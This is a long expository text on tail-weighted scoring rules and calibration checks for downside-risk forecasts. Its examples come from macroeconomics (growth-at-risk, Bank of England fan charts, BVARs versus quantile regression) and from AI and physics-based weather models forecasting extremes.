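| Threshold | Censored likelihood | Conditional likelihood | twCRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent quantile | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 per cent quantile | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 per cent quantile | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At the 5 per cent quantile, the twCRPS couldn't rule out any model, even with nearly 5,800 forecasts, while the censored likelihood ruled out all but realized GARCH with Student t shocks. The twCRPS ranked realized GARCH with normal shocks first at all three thresholds but never ruled out the Student t version, so the Student t version is the safer choice. At the 1 per cent quantile, where only about 60 days fell in the tail, three models remained even under the censored likelihood.

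A smaller set is more decisive but not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows which model of the S&P 500 is best. The study also compares only tail-focused scores with one another, so it doesn't show whether the unweighted log score would have separated the models equally well, the question Lerch and colleagues raised.

### Choosing which test to run

The two theorems are compatible. The best test uses the log score over the whole distribution if one of the forecasts is right everywhere, and the log score with everything outside the tail censored if one is right in the tail and the user has no interest in the rest. Neither theorem implies any advantage to testing with the twCRPS or the qwCRPS, and neither covers the usual case, in which both forecasts are wrong even in the tail. There, de Punder and colleagues accept that there is generally no single best test, and recommend looking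 at other scores as well.

Researchers still disagree about whether a forecaster's record in ordinary years should count as evidence about the tail. It should if the forecasts come from a model with a fixed shape, such as a normal distribution whose standard deviation changes over time. Ordinary years then show whether the standard deviation, which determines the tail, is right. But this inference is only as reliable as the assumed shape. If the forecaster estimates the 5 per cent quantile separately from the median, a good record at the median is weak evidence about the forecaster's accuracy in crashes.

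Evaluators should test for a difference in both the unweighted log score and the tail score. A significant lead in the unweighted log score shows that one forecaster is better overall, but the lead may come entirely from the centre or the upper tail. An insignificant difference in the tail score often means only that there were too few bad outcomes to detect one.

In their version of the simulation comparing the normal and Student t distributions, de Punder and colleagues used 20 expected tail outcomes instead of five. The censored scores almost never picked the wrong forecast, which suggests that 20 may be enough. With a threshold at the 5 per cent quantile, 20 expected tail outcomes require 400 forecasts, which take less than two years to collect if they are daily and 100 years if they are quarterly. A bank can therefore test its daily forecasts this way, but a central bank will rarely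 have data on enough recessions to determine which of two growth forecasts has the better tail.

### Crises, exclusions and repeated tests

When one or two crises dominate the average, the evaluator should plot the running total of the score differences. A steady slope means one forecaster is better in most periods, while a flat line with a single jump means the result depends on one episode. For A and B under the twCRPS, the line falls by 0.12 in each ordinary year and jumps by 0.68 in each crash, so a single crash cancels the lead A builds over almost six ordinary years.

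Many evaluators also report results with and without 2008 and 2020. This shows how much the conclusion depends on those years, but the main result should include them. Dropping years because they turned out badly is selection by outcome, and it rewards forecasters who understate the tail. In the 40-year example, DM was −1.05 with all four crashes. Without two of them it is −2.69, and A appears to be significantly better only because the evaluator removed half of the evidence in B's favour. An evaluator might argue for leaving out 2020 because no economic model could have foreseen a lockdown, but should make that argument before seeing the scores and apply the same rule to good surprises, such as the rebound that followed.

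Trying several weights also raises the chance of a false positive. An evaluator who runs five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each weight, has a 23 per cent chance of at least one. Tests at neighbouring thresholds overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5 per cent. The simplest protection is to name one weight in advance and report the results for all others as supplementary. If no weight has priority, the evaluator can divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Holzmann and Klar tried three thresholds in each tail of the Deutsche Bank returns. With six tests, DM has to exceed 2.64 in absolute value, so their 2.30 for losses is not significant.

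## What a tail-weighted score cannot show, and the checks to run beside it

A statistically significant lead in a tail score shows only that one forecaster did better than another, and both may be bad. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI weather systems with ECMWF's physics ensemble on two-day-ahead forecasts of heat far beyond the local record. All four beat the ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by at least 55 per cent. Yet two of them forecast such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two only about two-thirds as often. Their scores were so much better because the physics ensemble over-forecast such heat by a factor of eight.

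A tail score also combines how well a forecaster judges the frequency and severity of bad outcomes with how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones. Splitting the average score into the part from cases where the event occurred and the part from all other cases can help explain a result. For ordinary heat records, 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's lead over the physics ensemble came from cases in which no record fell, so the system scored better by raising fewer or milder false alarms. For cold far beyond the record, its lead came from cases in which the cold arrived, where its average score was 0.38 degrees against the ensemble's 0.74. Only the total is a proper score, so the two parts can explain a ranking but shouldn't replace it.

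### The shape of the far tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper score can guarantee a noticeable penalty for a forecast with the wrong kind of extreme tail. The result covers the tail index γ, which measures how slowly the probability of a loss shrinks as the loss gets larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a loss greater than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/γ). The normal distribution has γ = 0 because its tail falls faster than any power of x.

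The proof uses a mixture. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and suppose the forecaster reports

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

However small ε is, nearly all the probability sufficiently far out comes from H, so F has the tail index of H. To see what this mistake costs, write S(F, G) for the expected score of report F when the outcome has distribution G. If the outcome had distribution F, no report could beat F, so S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F). An outcome from F comes from G with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, which gives

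(1 − ε)S(F, G) + εS(F, H) ≤ (1 − ε)S(G, G) + εS(G, H)

Propriety also means that S(F, H) can't be lower than S(H, H). Substituting and rearranging,

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [ε/(1 − ε)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The last bracket doesn't depend on ε. If it is finite, a small enough ε makes the penalty for the mistake arbitrarily small, even though the tail index is still wrong.

Suppose daily percentage returns are standard normal, and a forecaster mixes in 1 per cent of a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 0.5.

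| | True distribution | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent quantile | −1.64 | −1.65 |
| Expected shortfall at 5 per cent | −2.06 | −2.11 |
| 1 per cent quantile | −2.33 | −2.35 |
| 0.01 per cent quantile | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Probability of a return below −10 | about 1 in 10²³ | about 1 in 20,000 |

The mixture raises the expected CRPS by 0.0004 per cent and the expected threshold-weighted CRPS below −1.64 by 0.004 per cent. It worsens the log score by at most 0.01, because its density is never less than 99 per cent of the true density.

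*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. Asking the forecaster for more figures doesn't solve it either. Expected shortfall can be scored if the forecaster also states the Value-at-Risk, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite number of additional figures makes the tail index scorable.

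For work at the 5 per cent level, the result matters little, because the mixture that hardly changes the score also hardly changes the 5 per cent quantile or the expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves suggest that users usually care about these figures rather than the tail index. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, by Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, objects that the same construction would discredit scores used for ordinary purposes. A tiny share of very distant outcomes can give a distribution any variance, with almost no effect on its expected score. If nε is far below 1, a sample of n outcomes probably contains none from H, so no method could detect the difference.

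This reply is convincing for the part of the tail that the data cover, but it doesn't help someone who wants to extrapolate further. The model with the best tail score over twenty years isn't necessarily the best guide to a loss expected once in a thousand years, because its estimate of that loss depends on an assumed tail shape that must be justified separately. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that forecasts with nearly equal expected scores may have quite different extreme tails.

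### Counting outcomes below the quantile

The simplest absolute check is to count how often the outcome fell below the forecast 5 per cent quantile. If the quantiles are right and the breaches are independent, the count over n forecasts has a binomial distribution with mean 0.05n and variance 0.05 × 0.95 × n.

If the chance of a breach is 5 per cent each day, the number of breaches in 250 daily returns has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4, and there is a 97 per cent chance that it lies between 6 and 20. A count of 21 or more suggests that the forecast understates the risk, and a count of 5 or fewer suggests that it overstates it. The check detects large errors fairly reliably. If the true chance of a breach is 10 per cent, the count exceeds 20 about 83 per cent of the time, but if it is 7.5 per cent, the count does so only about a third of the time.

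With 40 annual growth forecasts, the expected number of breaches is 2, and any number from 0 to 5 is compatible with correct quantiles. The check would reject the quantiles only if there were at least 6 breaches, three times the expected number.

Breaches often cluster, which makes extreme counts more common than the binomial distribution implies. For one-day-ahead forecasts, clustering is a fault, because if a breach today makes one tomorrow more likely, the forecaster is adjusting too slowly to a rise in volatility. For forecasts of overlapping four-quarter growth, breaches will cluster even if the forecasts are perfect, so the evaluator should count only non-overlapping periods.

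### Checking how often and how severe

The values F(y) from the usual calibration check, called probability integral transforms (PITs), extend the count to every level. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. In a histogram with 20 bars, the leftmost bar shows the share of outcomes below the forecast 5 per cent quantile.

Opposite errors can cancel in the histogram. Allen, Koh and colleagues describe a forecaster whose histogram is flat even though the forecasts are biased upwards half the time and downwards the other half. They also prove that a flat histogram doesn't guarantee a calibrated tail.

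Evaluators might be tempted to draw the histogram for the bad outcomes alone. This brings back the forecaster's dilemma, and Allen and colleagues, in their study of severe weather, show that even a perfect forecaster's histogram then becomes strongly skewed. Their remedy is to compare each bad outcome with the forecast distribution below the threshold t, by computing

F(y)/F(t) for each y ≤ t

If the forecast has the right tail shape, these values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of zero, the growth forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 gives 0.42 for growth of −1 and 0.04 for growth of −3. Many values close to 0 would mean that recessions tend to be deeper than forecast.

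Like the conditional likelihood score, this checks severity only. Allen, Koh and colleagues therefore define tail calibration by two conditions. Stated for losses, they are:

- **Occurrence.** The number of outcomes at or below t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities F(t), should be close to 1.
- **Severity.** The values F(y)/F(t) for those outcomes should be evenly spread between 0 and 1.

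Formally, both must hold in the limit as t moves further into the tail, but in practice the evaluator checks them at a few thresholds that still leave enough outcomes to test.

Checking only how often large losses occur isn't enough either. Suppose a forecaster's volatility figures have the right long-run distribution but are unrelated to actual volatility. The average forecast probability of a large loss is correct. But large losses come mostly on days of high volatility, when the forecaster's figure is usually too low, so the losses are much worse than the forecasts allowed for.

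To illustrate the occurrence check, suppose a forecaster gives a recession a 30 per cent chance in each of ten years that begin with tight financial conditions, and a 5 per cent chance in each of thirty other years. The expected number of recessions is 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Eight occur, so the occurrence ratio is 1.8, which is suspicious, though eight is within two standard deviations of the expected number. If seven of the eight came in the tight years, the ratio is 2.3 in those years and 0.7 in the others. Seven or more recessions in ten years would happen only 1 per cent of the time if the 30 per cent were right, so the forecaster probably puts the chance of recession far too low when conditions are tight.

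Splitting the cases by information available beforehand, as in this example, also exposes a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution. Such forecasts can be perfectly tail calibrated over all years, but they will understate the risk in dangerous years.

Allen, Koh and colleagues applied their checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected ECMWF's ensemble with two statistical models, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1 per cent better, but the model gave heavy rain far too little probability. It clearly failed both conditions at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the wettest 1 and 0.5 per cent of cases.

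The GEV model did much better, though not perfectly. Its p-values at these thresholds were 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence, and 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. The tests treat all the forecasts as independent, but rainfall at neighbouring stations isn't independent, so the evidence against either model is weaker than the p-values imply. The comparison also used the unweighted CRPS, and a tail-weighted score might have ranked the GEV model above the logistic one. But no score could have shown that the logistic model's tail probabilities were too low.

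The severity values, like the truncated CRPS, are undefined when no ensemble member falls below t. Allen and colleagues advise using the severity check only when at least about ten members are expected beyond the threshold.

### When volatile periods dominate the average

Because the CRPS and its threshold-weighted version penalise errors in proportion to scale, their averages can hide poor forecasts for calm periods or small-scale series. Giving each series its own threshold doesn't fix this. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues simulated two series, one with twice the scale of the other, and set each series' threshold at its own 90 per cent quantile. The average score still depended more on forecast accuracy for the larger-scale series.

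They suggest a scaled version. Let S be the threshold-weighted CRPS, and let e(F) be the score that the forecaster would expect if F were true:

e(F) = ∫ u(z)F(z)(1 − F(z)) dz

Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, the scaled score is

S(F, y)/e(F) + log e(F)

The scaled score is proper. If the true distribution is G, the expected value of S is at least e(G), so the expected scaled score is at least e(G)/e(F) + log e(F). This lower bound is smallest when e(F) = e(G), and the honest report, F = G, attains that minimum.

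Without a threshold, a normal forecast with twice the correct standard deviation adds 0.09 to the expected CRPS if the true standard deviation is 1, and 0.92 if it is 10. It adds 0.27 to the expected scaled score in both cases. With a sharp threshold, the scaled score treats small proportional errors in the tail equally at every scale, a property Ólafsdóttir and colleagues call local tail-scale invariance. The censored likelihood score also has this property, but it needs a density.

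The scaled score works badly with a fixed threshold that some forecasts hardly reach. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent years, the correct forecast for a calm year gives growth below zero a probability of only 0.13 per cent, so e(F) is 0.0004. If growth in that year were −1, S/e(F) would be about 2,600, against 0.8 for the same outcome in a turbulent year, and that one surprise would decide the whole comparison. The threshold should therefore vary with the scale of each series.

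Simpler ways of rescaling can make a score improper. Dividing the CRPS by the forecast's own standard deviation rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. A correct normal forecast would score 0.56 on average, while one with the right mean and an enormous standard deviation would score 0.23. The log e(F) term in the scaled score is meant to prevent this.

Another common practice is to divide each score by a reference forecast's score for the same case. Because the reference score depends on the outcome, this weights cases by outcome, and in the wrong direction. If the reference is the normal forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, its CRPS is 0.47 when growth is 2 and 1.99 when growth is −1, so the recession year gets less than a quarter of the weight of the ordinary one. Dividing the average score by the average reference score is much less harmful, since every forecaster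 has the same divisor, but Bolin and Wallin note that such skill scores are still improper in general. The safe choice is to divide each score by something known in advance, such as the standard deviation of the series over the previous five years.

Scale dependence can be desirable. A bank that cares about its total losses in euros should want its largest portfolios to count most. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases by county, where a scale-invariant score would put more weight on each person in a small county than on each person in a large one.

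### Newer proposals for the extremes

Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of their average. When an outcome is extreme, its CRPS is roughly its distance from the forecast, so the largest scores have a tail like that of the outcomes. If a forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, the scores for extreme cases approximately follow the same generalised Pareto distribution (a standard model for extremes) as the outcomes. The scores of a forecaster who knows more about current conditions will follow a different distribution.

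To measure this, Taillardat and colleagues fit the Pareto distribution to the outcomes beyond a high threshold. They then compare the fitted distribution with the scores from the same cases, using the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of fit, and turn the p-value into an index that is 0 for the long-run forecast and close to 1 for a very informative one. For six-hour rainfall in France, forecasting methods that model the extreme tail explicitly scored higher on the index, whatever the threshold.

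The index measures how much a forecaster knows about extremes, which an average score can't isolate. But it uses only the extreme cases, so a forecaster can raise it by exaggerating. In a simulation with a million cases, the highest index went to a forecaster who overstated the average outcome by half. Taillardat and colleagues would first discard any forecaster who isn't auto-calibrated. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever they issue a distribution F, the outcomes follow F. No real forecaster meets that condition exactly, and it is hard to verify in the tail. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find the idea useful but see no clear way to turn it into a general rule for ranking forecasts.

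*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) attempts to score the tail index, γ, itself. The method divides each of the k worst losses by the (k+1)th worst. If the loss distribution has a heavy tail, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution that depends only on γ. The evaluator finds the γ that each model implies and uses a proper scoring rule to score the corresponding Pareto distribution against the observed ratios.

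For example, suppose the four worst returns are −10, −6, −5 and −4, and k = 3. The ratios are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.25. Under the log score, a model with tail index γ gets an average of

log γ + (1 + 1/γ)m

where m is the average logarithm of the ratios, here 0.515. A model with γ = 0.5 scores 0.85 and one with γ = 0.25 scores 1.19, so the heavier tail fits better. The best possible γ is m itself, which is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index.

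The method avoids Brehmer and Strokorb's result by moving the threshold outwards as the sample grows, so that the limiting tail eventually determines the ranking. With a finite sample, the difficulty remains. In the mixture example, the heavy-tailed component dominates only for returns below about −3.4, which occur roughly once every five or six years, so collecting 50 of them would take nearly three centuries.

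Two models with the same γ tie even if one gives large losses ten times the probability that the other does. The user also has to choose k, and Bladt and Øhlenschlæger suggest averaging over a range of k in which the ranking is stable. The theory assumes a heavy tail and independent outcomes from one unchanging distribution. These assumptions suit Bladt and Øhlenschlæger's application, the size of motor insurance claims, much better than forecasts of growth or returns that change with conditions.

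### What to report beside the score

For most evaluations of downside risk, these are the most useful additions:

- The ordinary CRPS or log score, and the tail score of a simple reference forecast such as the historical distribution.
- The number of outcomes in the tail, and how many separate episodes they came from.
- The number of outcomes below the 5 per cent quantile, with the range expected if the quantiles were right.
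- The occurrence ratio at the chosen threshold, separately for periods that began with high and low risk, and the severity values if there are at least 20 or so tail outcomes.
- The average tail score in calm and volatile periods, or for each series if the evaluation pools several.
- The quantile-score curve, if the forecasts include enough quantiles to draw one.
- The most extreme level that the data can support, with any figure beyond it labelled as an extrapolation.

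## What tail-weighted scores have shown in practice

Gneiting and Ranjan applied their weighted scores to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. The Bank published these as fan charts, whose bands usually widen at longer horizons. The bands come from a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two normal curves with different spreads, so the risks can be larger on one side. Past forecast errors and the judgement of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee determined the spread and the skew.

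The benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own past values. Over 45 quarters, the Bank's forecasts for the next quarter had an average lower-tail qwCRPS of 0.036, against 0.071 for the autoregression. The test statistic was −3.12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Seven quarters ahead, the scores were 0.083 and 0.127. The Bank's score was still 35 per cent lower, but the difference wasn't significant, because 45 quarters contain only about six separate seven-quarter spans.

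The fan charts also did well in a later comparison. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared them with quantile regressions that used inflation expectations, oil prices and other indicators, on forecasts from 2004 onwards. It used a weighted likelihood ratio, the kind of comparison that Gneiting and Ranjan showed to be improper. Positive values favour the fan charts. With the weight on low inflation, the results ranged from 3.7 for the current quarter to 1.7 three years ahead. With the weight on the centre, they ranged from 1.8 to 4.1. The two weights distort the comparison in opposite directions, so the fan charts' lead under both is probably real.

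### Growth-at-risk in the United States

Most growth-at-risk studies use quantile regression, following Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), much as the New York Fed does for its *Outlook-at-Risk*. The method estimates each quantile separately, so it can show tight financial conditions lowering the 5 per cent quantile a lot and the 95 per cent quantile hardly at all.

The lower quantiles of a symmetric distribution can also move more than the upper ones if growth tends to slow when volatility rises. *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2020) gives the example of a normal distribution that moves from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean −2 and standard deviation 2. The 5 per cent quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95 per cent quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29.

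They therefore asked whether a model with changing volatility could forecast recession risk as well as quantile regression. Their models are Bayesian vector autoregressions (BVARs), which predict each variable from recent values of all the variables and pull the many coefficients towards zero to keep the estimates stable. The five variables are GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's policy rate and an index of financial conditions. A second version adds a common volatility factor that also affects the growth forecast directly, so its forecasts can be skewed.

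The forecasts run from 1985 to mid-2018 and use the GDP, inflation and unemployment data available at the time. The table gives each BVAR's score divided by the quantile regression's score, so values below 1 favour the BVAR. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 10 per cent level. The qwCRPS uses the standard weight (1 − α)² on 19 quantile levels.

| Score | Horizon | BVAR | BVAR with volatility factor |
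|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of the median forecast | 1 quarter | 0.875* | 0.883* |
| Root mean squared error of the median forecast | 4 quarters | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Lower-tail qwCRPS | 1 quarter | 0.941 | 0.935 |
| Lower-tail qwCRPS | 4 quarters | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| Quantile score at the 5 per cent level | 1 quarter | 1.099 | 0.978 |
| Quantile score at the 5 per cent level | 4 quarters | 0.877 | 0.899 |

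Both BVARs score 6 to 9 per cent better than quantile regression on lower-tail qwCRPS. If the evaluation stops in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, their advantage at the four-quarter horizon grows to 16 or 17 per cent. None of these differences is significant.

One quarter ahead, the simple BVAR has a better qwCRPS than quantile regression but a worse 5 per cent quantile. The BVAR's quantile was too low, as growth fell below it in only 2 of 134 quarters, when about 7 were expected. Growth fell below the quantile regression's 5 per cent quantile in 6 quarters. Quantile regression also has the better joint score for Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall, and the difference is significant at the 10 per cent level.

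The qwCRPS doesn't reveal this because the 5 per cent level accounts for only about 5 per cent of the quantile regression's weighted score. Doing 10 per cent worse at that level adds half a per cent to the total, which better forecasts at higher levels easily offset. A reader who used the qwCRPS to judge forecasts of recession risk would conclude that the BVAR was better at forecasting the worst outcomes, when it was probably worse.

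### When quantile regression goes wrong

Carriero and colleagues find the opposite conflict when they replace the index of financial conditions with a measure of turbulence. This measure tracks how far the recent co-movement of large financial firms' share returns departs from its historical pattern. The BVAR's risk estimates hardly change, but at one point quantile regression gives an expected shortfall below −30 per cent for annualised growth in the next quarter and about −40 per cent for average growth over the next four quarters.

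For forecasts one quarter ahead from 1985 to 2011, the simple BVAR's 5 per cent quantile scores 35 per cent better than the regression's, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. But its lower-tail qwCRPS is 6 per cent worse, because its central forecasts are much less accurate in this sample, with a root mean squared error 27 per cent higher. An economist using this standard lower-tail score to choose between the models would have picked the regression, despite its implausible tail.

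Growth never fell below either model's 5 per cent quantile in those 108 quarters, even during the 2008 recession, so both quantiles were too low. With no breaches, the quantile score depends only on the average gap between the quantile and the outcome. That gap was 5.7 percentage points for quantile regression and 3.7 for the BVAR, so the BVAR overstated the risk less.

Quantile regression is fragile here because quarterly data contain few bad outcomes. Carriero and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that, for standard quantile regression to be reliable in the tail, the quantile level times the number of observations, divided by the number of explanatory variables (including the constant), should exceed 15 or 20. With 40 years of quarterly data, a level of 0.05 and three variables, the result is only 2.7. They also found that some estimated quantiles crossed. In one case, a few extra years of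 data moved a coefficient for the 75 per cent quantile from about −1 to about 0.1.

For unemployment, the bad tail is the upper one, so the signs were reversed before scoring. With the models estimated and scored on the full sample, the BVARs' qwCRPS was 14 to 22 per cent better than quantile regression's, and every difference was significant. On real-time forecasts, the BVARs' lead shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent and was never significant. On the quantile score for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, quantile regression did better, by 7 to 13 per cent.

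None of the models did well in absolute terms. From 1985 to 2018, unemployment rose by more than the forecast 95 per cent quantile 13 to 15 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent. The excess wasn't statistically significant, probably because the bad outcomes clustered in a few recessions and the four-quarter forecasts overlap.

Other studies report clearer gains from more flexible models. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) built a BVAR in which both volatility and skewness change over time and affect the economy directly. On quarterly American and British data, it forecast better than existing alternatives "in many cases". However, *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks* finds that the skew of American GDP growth towards bad outcomes from 1972 to 2018 is not statistically significant, which is a reason for caution about skewness in growth itself.

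*Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* reports better results for quantile methods. It compares quantile vector autoregressions with three conventional versions, two of which allow volatility to change, on 112 monthly American series over 40 years. The quantile models often did significantly better and were almost never significantly worse. Many of the gains were in labour-market series. Monthly data provide three times as many observations as quarterly data, which may partly explain why these results differ from those for GDP growth.

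### Fan charts and growth-at-risk in Britain

The Bank of England also publishes forecast distributions for GDP growth, as fan charts. *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* (Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel, 2023, preliminary draft) compared them with quantile regressions estimated on a panel of advanced economies. The regressions use stock-market volatility, the three-year change in credit relative to GDP, and recent growth.

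The draft gives quantile scores at five levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, but no CRPS or qwCRPS. The last two columns below approximate the CRPS and qwCRPS by applying the trapezoid rule to the published scores, assuming that the draft's absolute and relative scores cover the same forecasts. Each figure is the regression's score divided by the fan charts' score, so a value below 1 means the regression scored better.

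| Horizon | Quantile score at 5 per cent | Quantile score at the median | Approximate CRPS | Approximate lower-tail qwCRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.74 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 quarters | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 8 quarters | 0.76 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 12 quarters | 0.74 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The regression forecasts the 5 per cent quantile better at every horizon, and the fan charts forecast the median better. The standard lower-tail weight narrows the fan charts' overall lead but doesn't reverse it. A plain average of the five weighted scores gives the 5 per cent level a larger share, and would put the regression ahead by 2 or 3 per cent at every horizon except four quarters. The published scores could therefore support either ranking, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

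The regression's lead at the 5 per cent level is also less secure than it looks, because Lloyd and colleagues compared several versions of their model on out-of-sample quantile scores and then used the best one in the comparison with the fan charts. Their original baseline version would have led by only about 3 per cent at eight quarters and 7 per cent at twelve, instead of 24 and 26 per cent. A version estimated on British data alone would have been about 65 per cent worse than the fan charts at eight quarters.

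The draft has no significance tests, and its evaluation period contains only one severe recession. Before the financial crisis, the regression showed more uncertainty and more downside risk than the fan charts did, partly because British credit had grown quickly. This was a useful warning, but one crisis isn't enough to establish that the regression would also give a warning before the next crisis.

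Aikman and colleagues extended the comparison for GDP to early 2025 with new regressions, and concluded that the regressions were more accurate than the fan charts in the tails. With the weight on low growth, their likelihood-ratio results range from −1.5 to 0.6 across five horizons, and negative values favour the regressions. If these are ordinary test statistics, none is significant. Both the regressions and the GDP fan charts failed a joint test of calibration across horizons.

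### Weather extremes

Weather forecasters have far more data. Biegert and colleagues compared AI and physics-based models using forecasts from 702 start times in 2020 at 29,040 grid points around the globe, or about 20 million forecasts for each variable and lead time. The models forecast temperature, wind speed, air pressure and precipitation one to ten days ahead. Biegert and colleagues scored them at 101 thresholds, from the lowest value on record at each place to the highest.

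The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold moved from the whole distribution to the extremes. For monthly records, GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted score than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model for every variable, type of record and lead time. At very high thresholds, the forecasts' improvement over the historical distribution grew slightly for pressure, wind and precipitation, but shrank for temperature.

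These results are global averages. Biegert and colleagues also compared the models in about 580,000 individual cases, each a combination of place, variable and lead time. With the threshold at the historical 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28 per cent of cases, GraphCast in 26 per cent and the physics model in 19 per cent. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, they repeatedly swapped blocks of scores at random between each pair of models. They found no significant winner in 93.5 per cent of cases. In another 3.4 per cent, all the AI models significantly beat the physics model but none beat all its rivals. A single model was significantly best in the remaining 3.1 per cent.

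The models could still differ in quality in most places, because the test has few extreme outcomes to work with and requires the winner to beat every rival. If 2020 resembled earlier years, about seven of the 702 outcomes at each grid point would exceed the 99th percentile, and some of those would come from the same storm or heatwave. But a national weather service that wants the best model for its own region can't assume that the global ranking applies there.

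GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had an advantage in the main comparison because they started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that isn't available in real time, and were also scored against it. A second comparison started all the models from ECMWF's operational data and scored them against those data. GraphCast still had the best score most often, in 35 per cent of cases, but its developers had fine-tuned this version on data for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Pangu-Weather beat the physics model mainly on record winds and record low pressure.

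Biegert and colleagues report a parallel study of record heat, cold and wind in 2022, again with the same starting data and the same truth for every model. It compared the physics model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora. The result depended on the evaluation method:

- Scoring only the cases in which a record fell favoured the physics model.
- Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, after converting each model's forecasts into distributions, the physics model was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead.
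- Under a threshold-weighted squared error of the raw forecasts, the physics model was worst at longer lead times.

The AI models forecast records less often than the physics model did, so their errors were mostly missed records, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms. Calibration accounted for most of the differences in ranking, and the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones accounted for much less.

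Given that finding, the 2020 rankings may have been stable because converting single-number forecasts into distributions removed systematic errors, such as a tendency to forecast extreme heat too rarely, before scoring. If such errors are the main reason that rankings change in the tail, removing them will tend to keep the rankings stable.

Biegert and colleagues also tested how much fitting the conversion to the test data improves scores. For Pangu-Weather and the physics model only, they fitted it to data for 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. At the 1st and 99th percentiles, the ranking was largely unchanged, but both models' scores worsened by more than the gap between them. For extreme air pressure one day ahead, the scores became roughly six times as large.

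Ten days ahead, even FuXi, one of the leading models, scored worse on extremes at many grid points than a forecast based only on the usual weather for the time of year.

### How often the tail score changes the ranking

Carriero and colleagues' study applies several scores to the same forecasts, so the scores can be compared directly. It makes 20 out-of-sample comparisons between a BVAR and quantile regression for GDP growth, across two models, two horizons and several periods. It reports the unweighted log score but not the ordinary CRPS.

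| Other score | Comparisons with the same winner as the lower-tail qwCRPS |
|---|---|
| Unweighted log score | 20 of 20 |
| Root mean squared error of the median forecast | 18 of 20 |
| Quantile score at the 5 per cent level | 14 of 20 |

The 20 comparisons overlap, so they are not independent. Still, the score intended for the lower tail always led to the same conclusion as the log score, and it agreed with the accuracy of the central forecast more often than with the accuracy of the 5 per cent quantile.

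Tail weighting changed the ranking of the two Hungarian house-price models, but they had been only about 4 per cent apart on the unweighted score. In Lerch and colleagues' American growth forecasts, the overall leader also ranked first, or tied for first, in the lower tail.

Tail-weighted and ordinary scores disagree most when quantile regression is compared with models of the whole distribution. If a model derives its quantiles from a single centre and spread, an error in either affects every quantile, so the two scores usually agree. Quantile regression can forecast one quantile well and another badly, as it did for Pfarrhofer's inflation forecasts and for British growth. The standard lower-tail weight then averages across the quantiles and hides most of the difference.

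The gains are often large enough to matter but too uncertain to confirm. Carriero and colleagues report 24 out-of-sample differences in the lower-tail qwCRPS, including four for unemployment. They range from a 17 per cent lead for a BVAR to a 29 per cent deficit, and none is significant. For the same forecasts, 8 of the 24 differences in the 5 per cent quantile score are significant, all of them in the comparisons that use turbulence. In those comparisons, quantile regression had placed its low quantiles so far down that a few decades of data were enough to show the error.

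## Fitting and combining models with a tail-weighted score

Forecasters can also use these scores to build forecasts. They usually estimate a model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values with the best average log score on past data. Any other proper score can replace the log score. A risk manager who cares only about large losses might choose the parameters with the best average tail score, or use that score to set the weights when combining several models.

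### When the model is right

If the model is correct and the data are unlimited, fitting with any strictly proper score recovers the true parameters. A score restricted to the tail also recovers them for a normal distribution, because no two normal distributions agree throughout the tail. But in a finite sample, the tail score uses less of the data.

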